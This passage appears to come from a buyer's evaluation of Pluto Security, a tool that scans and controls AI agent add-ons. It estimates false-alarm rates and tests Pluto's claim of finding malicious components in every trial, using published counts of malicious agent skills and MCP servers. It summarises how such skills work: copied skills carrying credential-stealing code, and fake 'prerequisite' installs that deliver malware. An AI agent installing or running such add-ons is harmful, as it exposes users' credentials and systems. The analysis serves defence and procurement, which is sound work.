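The disruption from 200 false alarms a day depends on who receives them. Spread evenly over 2,000 employees, they would interrupt each person about once every ten working days, which most would tolerate. If half of them fell on a finance team of 50, each member would be interrupted twice a day, and the team would soon ask for an exemption.

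The trial can measure the false alarm rate fairly well. If 200 employees' agents each take 100 actions a day, they take 200,000 actions in two working weeks. A rate of 0.1% would then mean about 200 false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% about 20, a difference too large to be chance. The team should also count distinct causes, because one script that runs every hour could set off most of the alarms, and one new rule could stop them.

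### Did Pluto find malicious components in every trial?

Pluto says it found malicious components in every trial it ran, according to Under30CEO. If that is right, a buyer should expect Pluto to find some in the buyer's trial too. Under30CEO doesn't say how many trials there were or what counted as malicious.

Pluto had more than 30 customers in October, so suppose it ran 30 trials and found something in all of them. If 10% of similar companies had nothing to find, the chance of 30 positive results in a row would be about 4%, just low enough to rule out that 10% figure by the usual 5% standard. If Pluto had run only ten trials and found something in each, then by the same standard about a quarter of similar companies could still have nothing to find.

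The definition of "malicious" matters more than the number of trials. Pluto rated 37% of the connectors in its first catalogue high risk because of what they could do, regardless of what their developers intended. If "malicious" included add-ons like these, nearly every large company would have one, so the claim would be true but unremarkable.

Under a stricter definition, the result depends on how common malicious add-ons are, and published estimates vary widely. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes an audit in which Koi found that 12% of 2,857 skills were malicious. Hacker Noob Tips describes a larger study that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000 from two marketplaces, or about 0.16%. In the April count for ClawHub, the share was just under 1%.

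Pluto's median customer had 288 MCP servers. If a company had 288 add-ons picked at random, the chance of at least one being malicious would be about 37% at the lowest of these rates and 94% at a rate of 1%, and at 12% it would be practically certain. Thirty positive trials in a row would be all but impossible at the lowest rate, and would happen about one time in six at 1%. This is only a rough check, because employees don't pick add-ons at random and large companies have skills and extensions as well as MCP servers. It suggests the claim is believable for large companies, but only if malicious add-ons are fairly common or Pluto defines them fairly broadly.

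Popular malicious add-ons would also make the claim easier to believe. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. Zenity competes with Pluto, and the download count isn't a count of victims, but skills that common could easily turn up at many companies.

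The companies in Pluto's trials weren't a random sample, since some may have asked for a trial because they already suspected a problem. Pluto also has a strong interest in finding problems, because a trial that finds none rarely leads to a sale.

A malicious component on a laptop hasn't necessarily done any harm. Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 relied on the user to install a fake "prerequisite" that contained the malware, so an employee who skipped that step may have lost nothing. If Pluto reports a malicious component during a trial, the buyer should ask for its name, its version, the computer it was on and the behaviour that made it malicious, then have someone else examine it. Running another scanner isn't enough, since Perkal's team at Pluto found that several public scanners failed to flag malicious servers.

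### Public evidence on Pluto's performance

Pluto Security's home page quotes one named customer, Hans Gustavson, a chief information security officer whose employer it doesn't name. He says that Pluto "shows us what we never saw before", explains the risks and lets his team enforce its decisions. His statement is some evidence that the inventory is useful, since he presumably knew what his other tools showed. But it contains no numbers, and companies choose which customers to quote.

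Pluto's home page gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measured delay, and cites no independent test. The best outside support for Pluto's technical ability is that Microsoft and several software maintainers acted on its research. The PhantomBoard finding is also relevant to detecting malicious add-ons, but the sources reviewed here do not show how often the product wrongly stops an agent in a finance department.

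The most useful new evidence would be published test results for runtime control, preferably from a tester who chose the attacks and kept them secret from Pluto. Until those exist, a buyer can learn a good deal by asking existing customers how many alarms they get each day, how many are real, and which rules they have switched from observing to blocking. The last question matters because a customer that still blocks nothing after six months is using Pluto only as an inventory.
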